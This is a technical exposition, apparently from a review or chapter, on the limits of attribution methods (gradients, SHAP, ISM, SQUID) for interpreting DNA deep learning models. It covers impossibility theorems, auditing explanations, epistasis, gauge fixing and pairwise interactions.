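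How much a gradient proves about a model depends on what the user already knows about the model. If the user knows that the model is exactly linear, one prediction and the gradient determine it everywhere. But if the model may have tiny wiggles, its gradient can be far from its overall slope. The function 2*x* + 0.001 sin(5000*x*) never differs from 2*x* by more than 0.001, but its slope at zero is 7, or −3 if the sine term is subtracted instead of added.

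Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for such noisy linear functions, however small the permitted wiggles. Given any function in the class and any finite sample, we can bend the function near *x*<sub>0</sub> until it has the observed gradient. We can confine the bend to a neighbourhood small enough to contain none of the sampled inputs, so the outputs on the sample don't change.

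The same argument works for all differentiable functions, for all polynomials, and even for all smooth functions whose gradient stays below a known limit. Gradients become informative when a second limit restricts how quickly the gradient itself can change:

$$\|\nabla F(x)-\nabla F(y)\|\le\beta\,\|x-y\|$$

A gradient that changes slowly has to remain roughly correct for some distance. Taylor's theorem gives the size of the possible error:

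$$\big|F(x)-F(x_0)-\nabla F(x_0)\cdot(x-x_0)\big|\le\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|x-x_0\|^2$$

This resolves an apparent conflict with Bilodeau and colleagues, who found gradients reliable for very small changes. The gradient gives the slope at *x*<sub>0</sub>, but without a value for β, the user cannot apply it at any specific distance from *x*<sub>0</sub>.

Günther and colleagues show the same pattern for SHAP, which is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative once the depth is limited. SHAP is uninformative even for models that add up one deep tree per feature, although it recovers each tree's contribution exactly. A tree's contribution at *x*<sub>0</sub> gives no information about its output for a slightly different value, because a deep tree can have a cut anywhere.

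If the model class is rich, no finite number of explanations can prove what a model outputs on a new random sample. For any choice of outputs, the class contains a model that produces them and matches every explanation received so far. This result rules out only certainty, since a thousand similar gradients might still make some models much more likely than others. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work.

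### Auditing explanations from outside

All of this assumes that the explanations are honest. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) considers people who have reason to doubt that, such as job applicants who pool the decisions and explanations a company gave them.

They define a local explanation of a classifier *F* at *x* as a pair (*R<sub>x</sub>*, *g<sub>x</sub>*). *R<sub>x</sub>* is a region that contains *x*, and *g<sub>x</sub>* is a simple classifier that should agree with *F* throughout the region. The local loss is the probability that the two disagree on a random input from the region. The local mass is the probability that a random input falls in the region at all:

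$$L(x)=\Pr\big[g_x(x')\neq F(x')\,\big|\,x'\in R_x\big],\qquad \Lambda(x)=\Pr\big[x'\in R_x\big]$$

A company could achieve zero loss by choosing a region that contains only *x*, but such an explanation would add nothing to the prediction.

The auditor receives *n* random inputs with their predictions and explanations, and must estimate how often the local loss exceeds some threshold. Let λ be the smallest local mass of any explanation. If *n* is below roughly 1/λ, every auditing procedure gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some classifier and set of explanations. A second theorem gives a procedure that succeeds with a number of inputs proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors and terms for the desired precision.

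This is because checking an explanation requires other inputs from its region, and finding one takes 1/λ random draws on average. The harder part of the proof shows that pooling a little evidence from many regions does not avoid this problem. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct two kinds of classifier whose explanations fail at different overall rates, but an auditor with only a few inputs from each region cannot tell them apart.

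They also give an example in which accurate explanations must have very small regions. The data lie on three concentric spheres in *d* dimensions, with radii slightly below 1, exactly 1 and slightly above 1. The classifier gives the middle sphere one label and the other two spheres another. Each explanation consists of a ball and a linear classifier, as with gradient methods. For any point on the outer sphere, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most 3<sup>1−*d*</sup>.

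A point on the middle sphere and the point directly above it on the outer sphere have different labels, but they lie so close together that a flat boundary rarely passes between them. When it doesn't, it misclassifies one of the two. A flat boundary can separate many such pairs only within a patch so small that the spheres look flat. In 20 dimensions, a mass of 3<sup>−19</sup> means about one random input in 1.2 billion falls in the ball.

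The example is deliberately extreme. In 20 dimensions, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is less than a millionth of their radius, and real classes need not be so close together. The theorem about 1/λ is more general, but it applies only to auditors who cannot choose their inputs. Someone who can run the model can sample inputs directly from the region.

### What carries over to sequences

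DNA does not satisfy the assumptions of the last two papers. Günther and colleagues assume that inputs have a continuous probability density, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg exclude data in which every feature often repeats the same value, as DNA letters do. The claims below about sequences are therefore inferences from the theorems and definitions, except where a source is named.

Gradients on sequences prove even less. The *x*(1 − *x*) construction showed that a network's predictions on every sequence are compatible with any saliency map. So if the network could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one sequence rules out nothing about its output on other sequences.

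A limit β on how quickly the gradient changes also helps less with sequences than with continuous data. With continuous data, any finite β makes the gradient informative, because some inputs lie close enough to *x*<sub>0</sub> for it to be accurate. In the one-hot table, the nearest other sequence is always √2 away. By the Taylor bound, the estimate *G<sub>b</sub>* − *G<sub>a</sub>* for a single replacement can therefore be wrong by as much as β, and the estimate for *k* replacements by as much as *k*β.

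Suppose the gradient predicts that replacing an A with a C will change the output by −0.2. If β is 0.05, the true change must lie between −0.25 and −0.15. If β is 1 and the output is a probability currently at 0.5, any change that keeps it between 0 and 1 remains possible. No finite β exists for a nonlinear ReLU network, because its gradient jumps where two different linear pieces meet.

Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few possible values. A DNA letter has only four, but their conclusion still holds for a different reason. The effect of one position can depend on others. Let *a* and *b* record whether each of two sites is intact, and compare the original sequence, where both are intact, with a baseline where neither is.

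| Model | SHAP or integrated-gradients score of each site | Effect of breaking one site |
|---|---|---|
| Either site is enough: *a* + *b* − *ab* | 0.5 | 0 |
| The sites add up: (*a* + *b*)/2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both sites are necessary: *ab* | 0.5 | −1 |

All three models receive the same scores, although breaking a site has no effect in one and removes the whole output in another.

The SHAP formula gives a more general result. If the baseline is one sequence that differs from the input at three or more positions, and the model's outputs are unrestricted, then any set of SHAP scores at those positions is compatible with any ISM map. The ISM map fixes the outputs only for the input and its single-letter neighbours. SHAP also depends on the outputs for the baseline and the sequences one letter away from it, which can be adjusted to produce any scores without changing the ISM map.

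ISM has the opposite strengths. It gives exact outputs for the original sequence and its single-letter neighbours but, for an unrestricted model, gives no information about any other sequence. Günther and colleagues' definition of "informative" is so weak that ISM meets it even for uniformly random DNA, because a random sequence of 200 letters has a nonzero chance, about 2 × 10<sup>−118</sup>, of being one that ISM tests.

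The same number is the local mass of the ISM neighbourhood, so an auditor who relied on random DNA would never see a sequence from it and could not audit an explanation of single-letter changes. The mass can be large in a mutation library. It is about 29% in the 1% library described earlier, which makes such an explanation easy to audit.

To draw conclusions beyond an input's neighbours, we need to know something about the model. In *Smooth Boolean functions are easy*, Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues (2015) study functions that take a list of yes-or-no values and return yes or no. The sensitivity *s* of such a function is the largest number of values in any one input that would each change the output if flipped alone. They prove that the outputs for all inputs within 2*s* flips of a given input determine the function everywhere.

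The proof uses a majority vote. Suppose we know the outputs of 2*s* + 1 neighbours of an input. The input's own output must match the majority, because otherwise at least *s* + 1 single flips would change it, and the limit is *s*. We can therefore work out the outputs one step further out, and repeat this until we have covered the whole space.

Gopalan and colleagues compare this with the known fact that a polynomial of degree *d* is determined by its outputs on all inputs within *d* flips of a given input. For DNA, the degree corresponds to the largest number of positions that interact. Single-letter changes determine the whole model only if the model is additive. If positions interact at most in pairs, we need the model's output on every sequence with up to two changes, which is 179,701 sequences for an input of 200 letters. If the model responds to a site only when all seven of its letters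 are intact, the degree is 7. Even if we treat each position only as intact or mutated, there are about 2.4 trillion combinations to test. Prior knowledge about which positions matter would reduce this number considerably.

### Easy and hard questions about one prediction

A user with complete access to a model can still find some questions too slow to answer. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, analyse how hard it is to compute several kinds of explanation for classifiers with yes-or-no features. They use these definitions:

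- A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the others take.
- A feature is necessary if every sufficient set contains it.
- A feature is redundant if no minimal sufficient set contains it. A set is minimal if removing any member would destroy the guarantee.

The global versions require the same property to hold for every input. For ReLU networks, the results are as follows.

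| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this feature necessary? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is this set sufficient? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does a sufficient set of at most *k* features exist? | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | Π<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete | coNP-complete |

One counterexample can prove that the answer to a coNP-complete question is no, but no method can settle every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Computer scientists widely believe that the classes Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> and Π<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> are harder still.

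Bassan and colleagues prove that a feature is necessary for a prediction exactly when changing that feature alone can change the class. Checking this takes one extra run of the network. This is the easy entry in the table, and it corresponds to ISM.

Biologists often want to know instead whether a feature is sufficient or redundant, for example whether a motif would keep the output high in any surrounding sequence. Neither of the two interchangeable sites in the earlier example is necessary, but each is sufficient by itself, so by this definition neither is redundant. An ISM score of zero shows only that the feature is not necessary.

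Some global questions are easier than their local versions. Bassan and colleagues explain that a single prediction can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets of features, but a model has only one minimal set that is sufficient for all inputs. That set contains every feature that is necessary for at least one input.

The global set is not useful in every case, though. If a network detects a motif anywhere in a sequence, every position is likely to be necessary for some input, so the set contains the whole sequence. For linear classifiers, the global problem is instead the harder one, since finding the smallest sufficient set takes polynomial time for one input but is coNP-complete for all inputs. These are all worst-case results, so an algorithm may still be fast for a particular network.

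### Do worst-case theorems apply to trained networks?

One objection to the impossibility theorems is that they cover models nobody would train. A network fitted to data by gradient descent is unlikely to fluctuate steeply just around the one input a user asks about. In the network that Sasse and colleagues tested, for example, gradients did carry information about the effects of real replacements.

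But Sasse and colleagues knew this only because they had also run ISM. Anyone who relies on gradients alone for a new network is assuming that it behaves like the networks other people have tested. That assumption can be reasonable, but the map is not evidence for it, and it failed for the more accurate of Valencia and Hendrix's two networks.

Günther and colleagues still consider local explanations helpful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They object to relying on them in high-stakes decisions, where people expect an explanation to be dependable.

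Another reply is to drop the axioms that lead to the impossibility result. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. It first defines attributions for indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, then adds up the attributions of the indicator functions that make up a model. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to methods that lack completeness, but dropping completeness does not guarantee correct answers about nearby behaviour.

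A local explanation can be informative about a model known to be smooth, if the smoothness is of the right kind. A limit on how fast the output changes is not enough for SHAP and integrated gradients, because Bilodeau and colleagues' construction still works under that limit. It is not enough for gradients either, which also require a limit, β, on how fast the gradient changes. The user must know β, so a developer who wants a saliency map to support firm conclusions would have to publish it with the map.

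The most practical reply is to ask a precise question and run the model to answer it. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this for a user who wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. If the output changes at most *L* times as fast as the feature, then testing *n* random values never raises a false alarm, and detects a real effect with probability at least

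$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a detection probability of 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs.

Because the input consists of discrete letters, small changes can be tested exhaustively. With four possible letters, three runs show exactly what each replacement at one position does, without any assumption about smoothness. Testing all combinations at ten positions takes 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, runs, which is feasible for a small network. With more positions, exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible.

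Estimating an average over a region takes much less computation than proving a guarantee about every sequence in it. Suppose a biologist wants to know how often a simple rule disagrees with the network's classification in a 10% mutation library. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 738 random sequences from the library are enough to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This sample size is the same for any sequence length and any network, but the estimate applies only to that library.

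## How do interactions between positions limit single-letter scores?

Suppose an attribution map gives −0.2 for replacing one letter and −0.3 for replacing another. These scores add up to −0.5, but if replacing both letters actually changes the output by −0.9, the two positions interact. Geneticists call such interactions epistasis. A map with one score per letter can't represent the extra −0.4, because it comes from the combination of the two replacements.

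Seitz and colleagues point out that the attribution methods most used in genomics, including ISM, saliency maps and integrated gradients, assume that the effects of letters add up locally. An ISM score is exact for the single replacement it measures, but the assumption matters when someone adds several scores together or applies a score to a sequence that differs elsewhere.

### Specific and global epistasis

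Specific epistasis is an interaction between particular positions, such as two letters that must match for a protein to bind. Global epistasis arises when the effects of all letters add up on a hidden scale φ, and a single curve *g* converts the total into the output:

$$y=g(\phi),\qquad \phi=\theta_0+\sum_{l}\sum_{c}\theta_{l:c}\,x_{l:c}$$

Here *x<sub>l:c</sub>* is 1 if letter *c* stands at position *l* and 0 otherwise.

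The sigmoid network from the earlier example has only global epistasis. There, a substitution that lowered the score from 6 to 2 reduced the probability by 0.117. If a second substitution would also reduce it by 0.117 alone, the two together lower the score to −2 and reduce the probability by 0.878, almost four times the sum of the separate reductions. Any two substitutions of the same size would interact this way, whatever their positions.

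One score per letter is enough to describe global epistasis if the curve that converts the summed scores into the output is also reported. Specific epistasis requires a separate number for each combination of letters that interact.

An interaction between two sites can be hard to distinguish from an additive sum with a ceiling. For the redundant sites A and B, the output *a* + *b* − *ab* equals min(*a* + *b*, 1) in all four possible cases, so both descriptions fit. A third, equally strong site could help to separate them. Under the ceiling, it would add nothing while A or B was intact, but if the redundancy were specific to A and B, it could still raise the output.

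### One function, three expansions

Even when we know a function completely, how much of it counts as interaction depends on the starting point we choose. The table shows *f* = *a* + *b* − *ab* split into a constant, an effect for each site and a pair term.

| Starting point | Formula | Constant | Site A | Site B | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sites intact | 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
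| Both sites broken | *a* + *b* − *ab* | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of all four states | 0.75 + 0.25*u* + 0.25*v* − 0.25*uv* | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The last row uses *u* = 2*a* − 1 and *v* = 2*b* − 1, which are +1 for an intact site and −1 for a broken one. Each site's coefficient in that row is half the site's average effect, because *u* or *v* changes by 2 when its site breaks.

All three formulas give the same four outputs. When the formula starts from the intact sequence, as ISM does, neither site has an effect of its own and the pair term accounts for the whole change. When it starts from a sequence with neither site, each site has the largest possible effect, and the pair term subtracts the amount by which the two effects together exceed the actual change.

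We can write all three as one formula. Let *q* be the probability that a site is intact, independently for each site. Then

$$f=(2q-q^2)+(1-q)(a-q)+(1-q)(b-q)-(a-q)(b-q)$$

Setting *q* to 1, 0 or ½ gives the three rows. The site coefficient, 1 − *q*, is the weight that site A received in the mutation libraries described earlier. The pair coefficient is −1 for every *q*; the last row shows it as −0.25 only because that row uses different units. Moving the sampled region therefore changes the site effects and the constant, but not this interaction.

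Averaging can also cancel out strong effects. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two sites is intact (XOR). In the same units, this function is 0.5 − 0.5*uv*. Each site's average effect is zero, although changing either site always flips the output.

Liu, Zeng and Gifford tested a rule of this kind in *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* (2019). They trained a network on artificial DNA in which a sequence was positive only if it contained CAGGTC and exactly one of GCTCAT and CGCTTG. The network learned the rule well, with a test AUC of 0.985. They then computed DeepLIFT scores, saliency maps and gradient times input for a sequence with all three patterns, which the network correctly classified as negative. Each method gave all three patterns scores of the same sign, so a reader could not have told from these maps that two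 of the patterns cancelled each other.

### A dispute over how simple proteins are

Protein geneticists have argued over whether to measure effects from one reference sequence or average them over many. In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) reanalysed 20 experiments that had each measured at least 40% of the possible combinations at 3 to 16 positions in a protein. Their "reference-free" method defines the effect of an amino acid at a given position as the average output of all sequences that have it there, minus the average output of all sequences. The effect of a pair is the average output of all sequences that have both amino acids, minus the overall average and the two single effects. The method uses a sigmoid curve to account for the limited range of the measurements.

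Single effects and the curve predicted a median of 91% of the variance in held-out data. Adding pairs raised the median to 96%, and three-way effects improved it by only about 2 percentage points. When Park and colleagues instead calculated effects from one wild-type sequence, models up to third order predicted less than 20% of the variance among more heavily mutated proteins in the median dataset. They concluded that earlier studies had found so much complex epistasis partly because of this method.

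Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), who had produced several of the 20 datasets, replied to a preprint of that work in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They objected that most of the original studies had estimated effects by least-squares regression, with 0 for the wild-type amino acid and 1 for the mutant, rather than by subtracting individual measurements. For positions with two possible amino acids, regression on 0 and 1 makes exactly the same predictions as regression on −1 and +1, and a linear formula converts one set of coefficients into the other. Park and colleagues acknowledge in their revised preprint that such a conversion exists.

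Their remaining disagreement is over what the coefficients mean when a model leaves out some interactions. Both sides use the example of a function that equals 1 for one of four genotypes and 0 for the rest, which is the redundant-site function with 0 and 1 swapped. If we fit only single effects to the four states of the redundant sites, the model predicts in either coding that breaking a site lowers the output by 0.5, but breaking one site in the wild type actually changes nothing. Park and colleagues are right that such a coefficient no longer measures a mutation's effect in the wild type. Dupic and colleagues are right that the choice of coding does not affect the predictions, but they also say that the wild-type interpretation is valid only if the model captures most of the relevant interactions.

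They also dispute that a small share of variance makes an interaction unimportant. In their simulation of 12 positions, three-way terms had the same total size as single and pair terms but barely improved the fit. The arithmetic of averaging explains part of this. If every site is equally often in each of its two states, a term

$$c\,(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)\cdots(x_k-\tfrac12)$$

contributes *c*²/4<sup>*k*</sup> to the variance. A three-way term therefore contributes one sixteenth as much as a single-site term with the same coefficient. It can still decide whether a particular mutation helps or harms a particular protein, which matters for evolution because mutations arise one after another.

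It is harder to tell whether the sigmoid curve reflects the measurement or real interactions between mutations. In one antibody dataset, 99.9% of the variants had no detectable binding, and adding the sigmoid raised the variance explained by single effects from 1% to 97%. Park and colleagues attribute this to the measurement's lower limit. Dupic and colleagues reply that this many variants at the limit can be the result of real high-order epistasis, where several mutations do nothing separately but together create binding. They also simulated a protein with additive effects, four negative pair interactions and no global curve. An additive fit to these data showed a bend that a researcher could easily have mistaken for a global curve. Park and colleagues had found in their own simulations that the sigmoid did not absorb specific interactions, but one of these simulations contained only three-way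 effects, which leave no additive trend for the sigmoid to bend.

In a later study, *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024) sampled from spaces of more than 10<sup>10</sup> sequences and found the rules for at least some proteins "remarkably simple". This does not settle the question, because the dispute is about interactions among three or more mutations, which the Wellcome Sanger Institute notes the researchers did not capture.

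One objection to using a single reference is that errors accumulate when researchers subtract many individual laboratory measurements. This largely doesn't apply to attribution, because a trained network normally returns the same output each time it is given the same sequence. ISM is therefore an exact reference-based analysis of the network.

### Choosing the region with a gauge

The choice between one reference and an average also arises when a biologist interprets the parameters of a single fitted model. *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) gives an example with one-letter sequences, where A has an output of 0 and B has an output of 2. A model with a constant, a parameter for A and a parameter for B can represent these outputs as (0, 0, 2), (1, −1, 1), or (*z*, −*z*, 2 − *z*) for any number *z*. The predictions are the same for every *z*, so no amount of data can determine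 it.

Physicists call such a freedom a gauge freedom, and they call adding a rule to remove it "fixing the gauge". Requiring the letter parameters to sum to zero gives (1, −1, 1), where 1 is the average output and the letters' parameters are deviations from it. Subtracting the mean gradient at each position does the same for a saliency map.

Pair models have far more freedom to change their parameters without changing their outputs. For 200 letters of DNA, a model with a constant, single-letter terms and pair terms has 319,201 parameters, but its outputs depend on only 179,701 independent combinations of them. That leaves 139,500 independent ways to change the parameters without affecting any output.

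Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, derived a family of rules that connects parameters to a chosen region. The user specifies the probability *p<sub>l</sub><sup>c</sup>* of each letter *c* at each position *l*, with positions independent. In what they call a hierarchical gauge, the parameters must average to zero under these probabilities:

$$\sum_c p_l^{c}\,\theta_l^{c}=0,\qquad \sum_{c}p_l^{c}\,\theta_{ll'}^{cc'}=0\ \text{ for every }c'$$

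The same condition applies when averaging the pair terms over *c*′. Each parameter then has a definite meaning:

- θ<sub>0</sub> is the average output in the region;
- θ<sub>*l*</sub><sup>*c*</sup> is the average effect of putting letter *c* at position *l* in sequences from the region;
- θ<sub>*ll*′</sub><sup>*cc*′</sup> is the average effect of putting in both letters, beyond the sum of their separate effects.

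Putting all the probability on one sequence gives the wild-type gauge, whose single-letter parameters are the model's ISM scores. Equal probabilities give the zero-sum gauge. A mutation library with independent changes gives a gauge between these two. The formula with *q* above is this construction for two sites.

Fixing the gauge re-expresses a pair model that already contains the interactions, so one model can give single-letter effects for many regions without refitting or new runs of the network. These effects are reliable only where the pair model is accurate.

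The choice of gauge also affects how large interactions appear. *Inferring interaction partners from protein sequences* (2016) uses the zero-sum gauge because this gauge attributes as much as possible to single positions and as little as possible to pairs. If an interaction is still large in this gauge, its size cannot come from single-letter effects that were shifted into the pair terms.

Posfai and colleagues applied their method to measurements of nearly all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions in GB1, a protein fragment that binds antibodies. A pair model explained 82% of the variance. In the zero-sum gauge, the wild type's predicted advantage over an average sequence was 4.47 on a log<sub>2</sub> scale, or about 22-fold. Single effects accounted for 2.32 of this and pairs for the other 2.15.

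They then chose a region of functional proteins with leucine or phenylalanine at position 41 and glycine at position 54. Replacing the amino acid at position 41 had an average effect of −3.39, and replacing the one at position 54 had an average effect of −3.75. The average interaction between these changes was +2.85, because either change alone destroyed most of the binding and adding the other had little further effect. The zero-sum gauge, which averages over mostly non-functional proteins, does not show this pattern directly.

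For a deep network, this approach is exact only if the user can run the network on every possible sequence. Martí-Gómez and colleagues analysed a nine-letter stretch of RNA in bacteria, which has 262,144 possible sequences. For a 200-letter stretch, researchers must first fit a simpler model to a sample of sequences.

### Interactions between AP-1 sites

SQUID can fit such a model. Its pair version adds a term for every two letters to the hidden score:

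$$\phi=\theta_0+\sum_{l,c}\theta_{l:c}\,x_{l:c}+\sum_{l<l'}\sum_{c,c'}\theta_{l:c,\,l':c'}\,x_{l:c}\,x_{l':c'}$$

It then passes φ through a flexible curve, so the pair terms need not account for global epistasis.

Seitz and colleagues used it to study ResidualBind-32, a network that predicts DNA accessibility in human cells. They found 50 stretches of the genome with two likely AP-1 sites, 4 to 20 letters apart, and fitted a pair model to a library of mutants around each. The pair models predicted the network's outputs better than additive ones, with or without the curve. Averaging the pair terms over the 50 stretches revealed two patterns:

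- Within a site, the interactions between damaging mutations were strongly positive. One such mutation is enough to stop AP-1 binding, so a second does less harm than its separate score suggests.
- Between sites, they were strongly negative. Breaking both sites lowered the output by more than the sum of the two separate losses, which suggests that the sites are partly redundant.

The negative terms match the −1 in the expansion around two intact sites. A map of single-letter scores would underestimate the loss from breaking both sites and overestimate the loss from two mutations in the same site.

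These are averages, and individual sequences can differ. In one stretch with three AP-1 sites, some pairs of sites interacted positively and others negatively. When Seitz and colleagues left out the curve, every pair appeared to interact positively, and by a similar amount. In this sequence, breaking one site caused most of the loss, and breaking another added much less. Without a curve to represent this levelling off, the model used its pair terms to represent it.

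Such false interactions can arise even when sites act independently. Suppose each of three sites multiplies the output by 4, so that the output falls from 64 to 16 when one site breaks and to 4 when two do. The first loss is 48 and the second is 12, so a model without a curve needs an interaction of +36 for every pair. On a logarithmic scale, the effects add and all the interactions are zero.

Dupic and colleagues warn of the opposite error, that a flexible curve might hide real interactions. But a curve that only levels off gives every pair of damaging changes an interaction of the same sign. The mixed signs that remained after Seitz and colleagues fitted the curve are therefore better evidence of specific epistasis than the uniform signs they found without it.

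To look for interactions that hold across sequence contexts, they also inserted partly mutated sites for two proteins, Nanog and Sox2, into random DNA and analysed the predictions of BPNet, a network trained on protein binding in mouse stem cells. The interactions were again positive within sites and negative between them. As the gap between the sites grew from 0 to 32 letters, the strength of their interaction rose and fell with a period matching the turns of the DNA helix. A single-letter map of one sequence could not have shown this, because the distance between the sites is fixed in any one sequence.

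Seitz and colleagues had computational difficulties with pair models of more than about 100 letters. At 100 letters the model has 44,851 independent parameters, and at DeepSTARR's 249 letters it would have 278,632, more than the 100,000 sequences in a standard SQUID library. Interactions are hardest to estimate in libraries that stay close to the original sequence, because each pair of replacements appears less often. A library of 100,000 sequences contains a given pair about 111 times at a 10% mutation rate, but only about once at 1%.

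### Second derivatives and double mutants

Pairwise ISM measures interactions directly. It makes two replacements separately and then together, and compares the results:

$$I_{ij}=F(x_{ij})-F(x_i)-F(x_j)+F(x)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>j</sub>* are the single mutants and *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the double mutant. The result is exact for those replacements in that sequence. Testing every pair in 200 letters takes about 300 times as many runs as ordinary ISM, and testing every pair in AlphaGenome's million-letter input would take about 4.5 trillion runs.

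The Hessian, the table of second derivatives, offers a cheaper estimate. Write *H<sub>ab</sub>* for the second derivative with respect to letter *a* at one position and letter *b* at another. For the replacements *a* → *a*′ and *b* → *b*′, a second-order Taylor approximation gives

$$I_{ij}\approx H_{a'b'}-H_{a'b}-H_{ab'}+H_{ab}$$

This has the weaknesses of the gradient in a worse form. A network built only from linear layers and ReLUs consists of linear pieces, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists. For example, such a network can compute the redundant-site function as

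$$F=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$$

With both sites intact, the Hessian gives an interaction of 0, while breaking both sites gives the true value of −1. Smooth activation functions avoid this failure, but the network's function can still vary freely between one-hot sequences. If *x* and *y* are one-hot entries at different positions, adding *c* · *x*(1 − *x*) · *y*(1 − *y*) to a network leaves its output and gradient unchanged at every sequence but shifts the mixed second derivative with respect to *x* and *y* by *c* or −*c*. Two networks can therefore have the same predictions and saliency maps for every sequence but different Hessians.

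PISA, a method from McAnany and colleagues (2026), is pairwise in another sense, because it scores the influence of each input letter on each output position. It applies to models that predict a value at each position along the genome, and it shows where a letter has its effect. But each score still belongs to one input letter, so PISA does not measure how the effect would change if another letter changed.

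Pairwise ISM can also miss interactions that involve more than two changes. If any one of three sites is enough for full activity, breaking one or two of them doesn't change the output, so all single and pair scores are zero. Pairwise ISM can even miss two redundant sites if each still works after any one mutation, because four letters must then change before the output falls.

Treating whole sites as units is one way to capture these cases. Testing every combination of ten sites, each intact or broken, takes 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 runs, fewer than pairwise ISM needs for 20 letters. However, the biologist must already know where the sites are, and a single-letter map may not reveal redundant ones.

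## What does sampling a whole neighbourhood reveal about DNA models?

A biologist who doesn't know where the sites are can generate thousands of mutants by randomly mutating the whole sequence, then look for patterns in the network's predictions. SQUID, a surrogate method from Seitz and colleagues, fits one simple model to the predictions for all the mutants. The same four researchers later developed SEAM, which computes an attribution map for each mutant and clusters the maps.

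### SQUID step by step

SQUID imitates the multiplex assay of variant effects, a laboratory experiment in which biologists measure the activity of thousands of mutated copies of one sequence. In SQUID, the network predicts the activity of each copy instead.

1. A program makes 100,000 copies of the chosen sequence and gives each letter in each copy a 10% chance of changing.
2. The network predicts the activity of every copy. The surrogate needs one number per copy, but many networks return a whole profile. ResidualBind-32, for example, returns 64 values along the sequence for each of 15 human cell lines, so Seitz and colleagues added up the 64 values for one cell line.
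3. A fitting program finds the surrogate that best accounts for the 100,000 predictions. The surrogate's letter effects are the attribution scores.

The surrogate has three parts. An additive score φ gives every letter at every position its own effect. A flexible curve *g*, which Seitz and colleagues build from 50 sigmoids, converts φ into an output, as in the earlier account of global epistasis. A noise model *p* then describes how far the network's outputs scatter around the curve. The network itself isn't random. The scatter comes from whatever the additive score leaves out, such as interactions between letters, and it can be wider at some levels of activity than at others. The program adjusts the letter effects, the curve and the noise model together to maximise

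$$\sum_{x}\log p\big(F(x)\,\big|\,g(\phi(x))\big)$$

where the sum runs over the mutated copies. Copies from a level of activity where the outputs scatter widely have less influence on the letter effects.

If *g* is a straight line and the scatter has the same width everywhere, this becomes ordinary least squares. Seitz and colleagues used such a linear surrogate, with a penalty on large coefficients, as one of their two versions of LIME. This version samples the same region as SQUID, so comparing the two isolates the effect of SQUID's curve and noise model.

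The curve matters because mutations stop adding up once a site is destroyed. In a 10% library, about 48% of the copies keep a seven-letter AP-1 site intact, 37% have one mutation in it and 15% have two or more. Two mutations usually remove almost all of the site's effect, so a third has little further effect. But a linear surrogate subtracts the same amount for a given mutation, however many others are present.

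For held-out mutants of one representative sequence, the linear surrogate's predictions had an R² (squared correlation) of 0.584 with the network's outputs, compared with 0.862 for SQUID's. SQUID also fitted significantly better across a set of 50 sequences. Comparing a surrogate's predictions with the network's own outputs gives direct evidence of faithfulness, but only within the sampled region.

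### Do similar sites get similar maps?

The 50 sequences, each a stretch of the human genome containing an AP-1 site, came from a test of consistency. Seitz and colleagues computed a map for each sequence, rescaled the maps to the same overall size and kept the site plus 15 letters on either side. They then measured how far each map lay from the average of all 50. SQUID's maps varied significantly less than those from ISM, saliency maps and both versions of LIME. They repeated the test on nine combinations of network and binding protein, and SQUID did better in almost all the comparisons. It also did better on weaker sites that differ from the standard site by one or two letters.

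Consistency is an imperfect measure. One LIME variant keeps a fixed number of scores and sets the rest to zero, and its maps became more consistent as it kept fewer scores, because they shared more zeros. Seitz and colleagues considered this an unfair advantage, so they set the same positions to zero in SQUID's maps before comparing the two methods. But smoothing also makes maps more alike, so the reservation about SQUID's overfitting test applies here too.

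Consistency was reasonable to expect because of how Seitz and colleagues chose the sites. They ranked the candidates with saliency maps or ISM, then hand-picked those that looked functional and stood apart from other sites. Two redundant sites side by side should produce a different map from a lone site, and a method that showed this difference would score worse on the same test.

The methods' averaged maps also agreed better than their maps of single sequences. For the mouse protein Nanog, Seitz and colleagues averaged the maps of 50 sequences. ISM, DeepLIFT and SQUID all showed the Nanog motif, along with a faint preference for A and T at intervals that match the turns of the DNA helix. In the map of a single sequence, SQUID seemed to leave less clutter beside the motif. A biologist who only wants to know the motif can therefore average maps from a method that needs less computation, while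 SQUID is more useful for explaining a single sequence.

### Predicting laboratory measurements

A harder test uses mutations whose effects biologists have measured. The data cover nearly all single-letter changes in 15 human regulatory sequences linked to disease, each 187 to 600 letters long. Seitz and colleagues correlated the measured effects with attribution scores from three networks, none of them trained on these experiments. Enformer, the largest, takes 393,216 letters as input, and the other two take 2,048. The table gives the average correlation over the 15 sequences.

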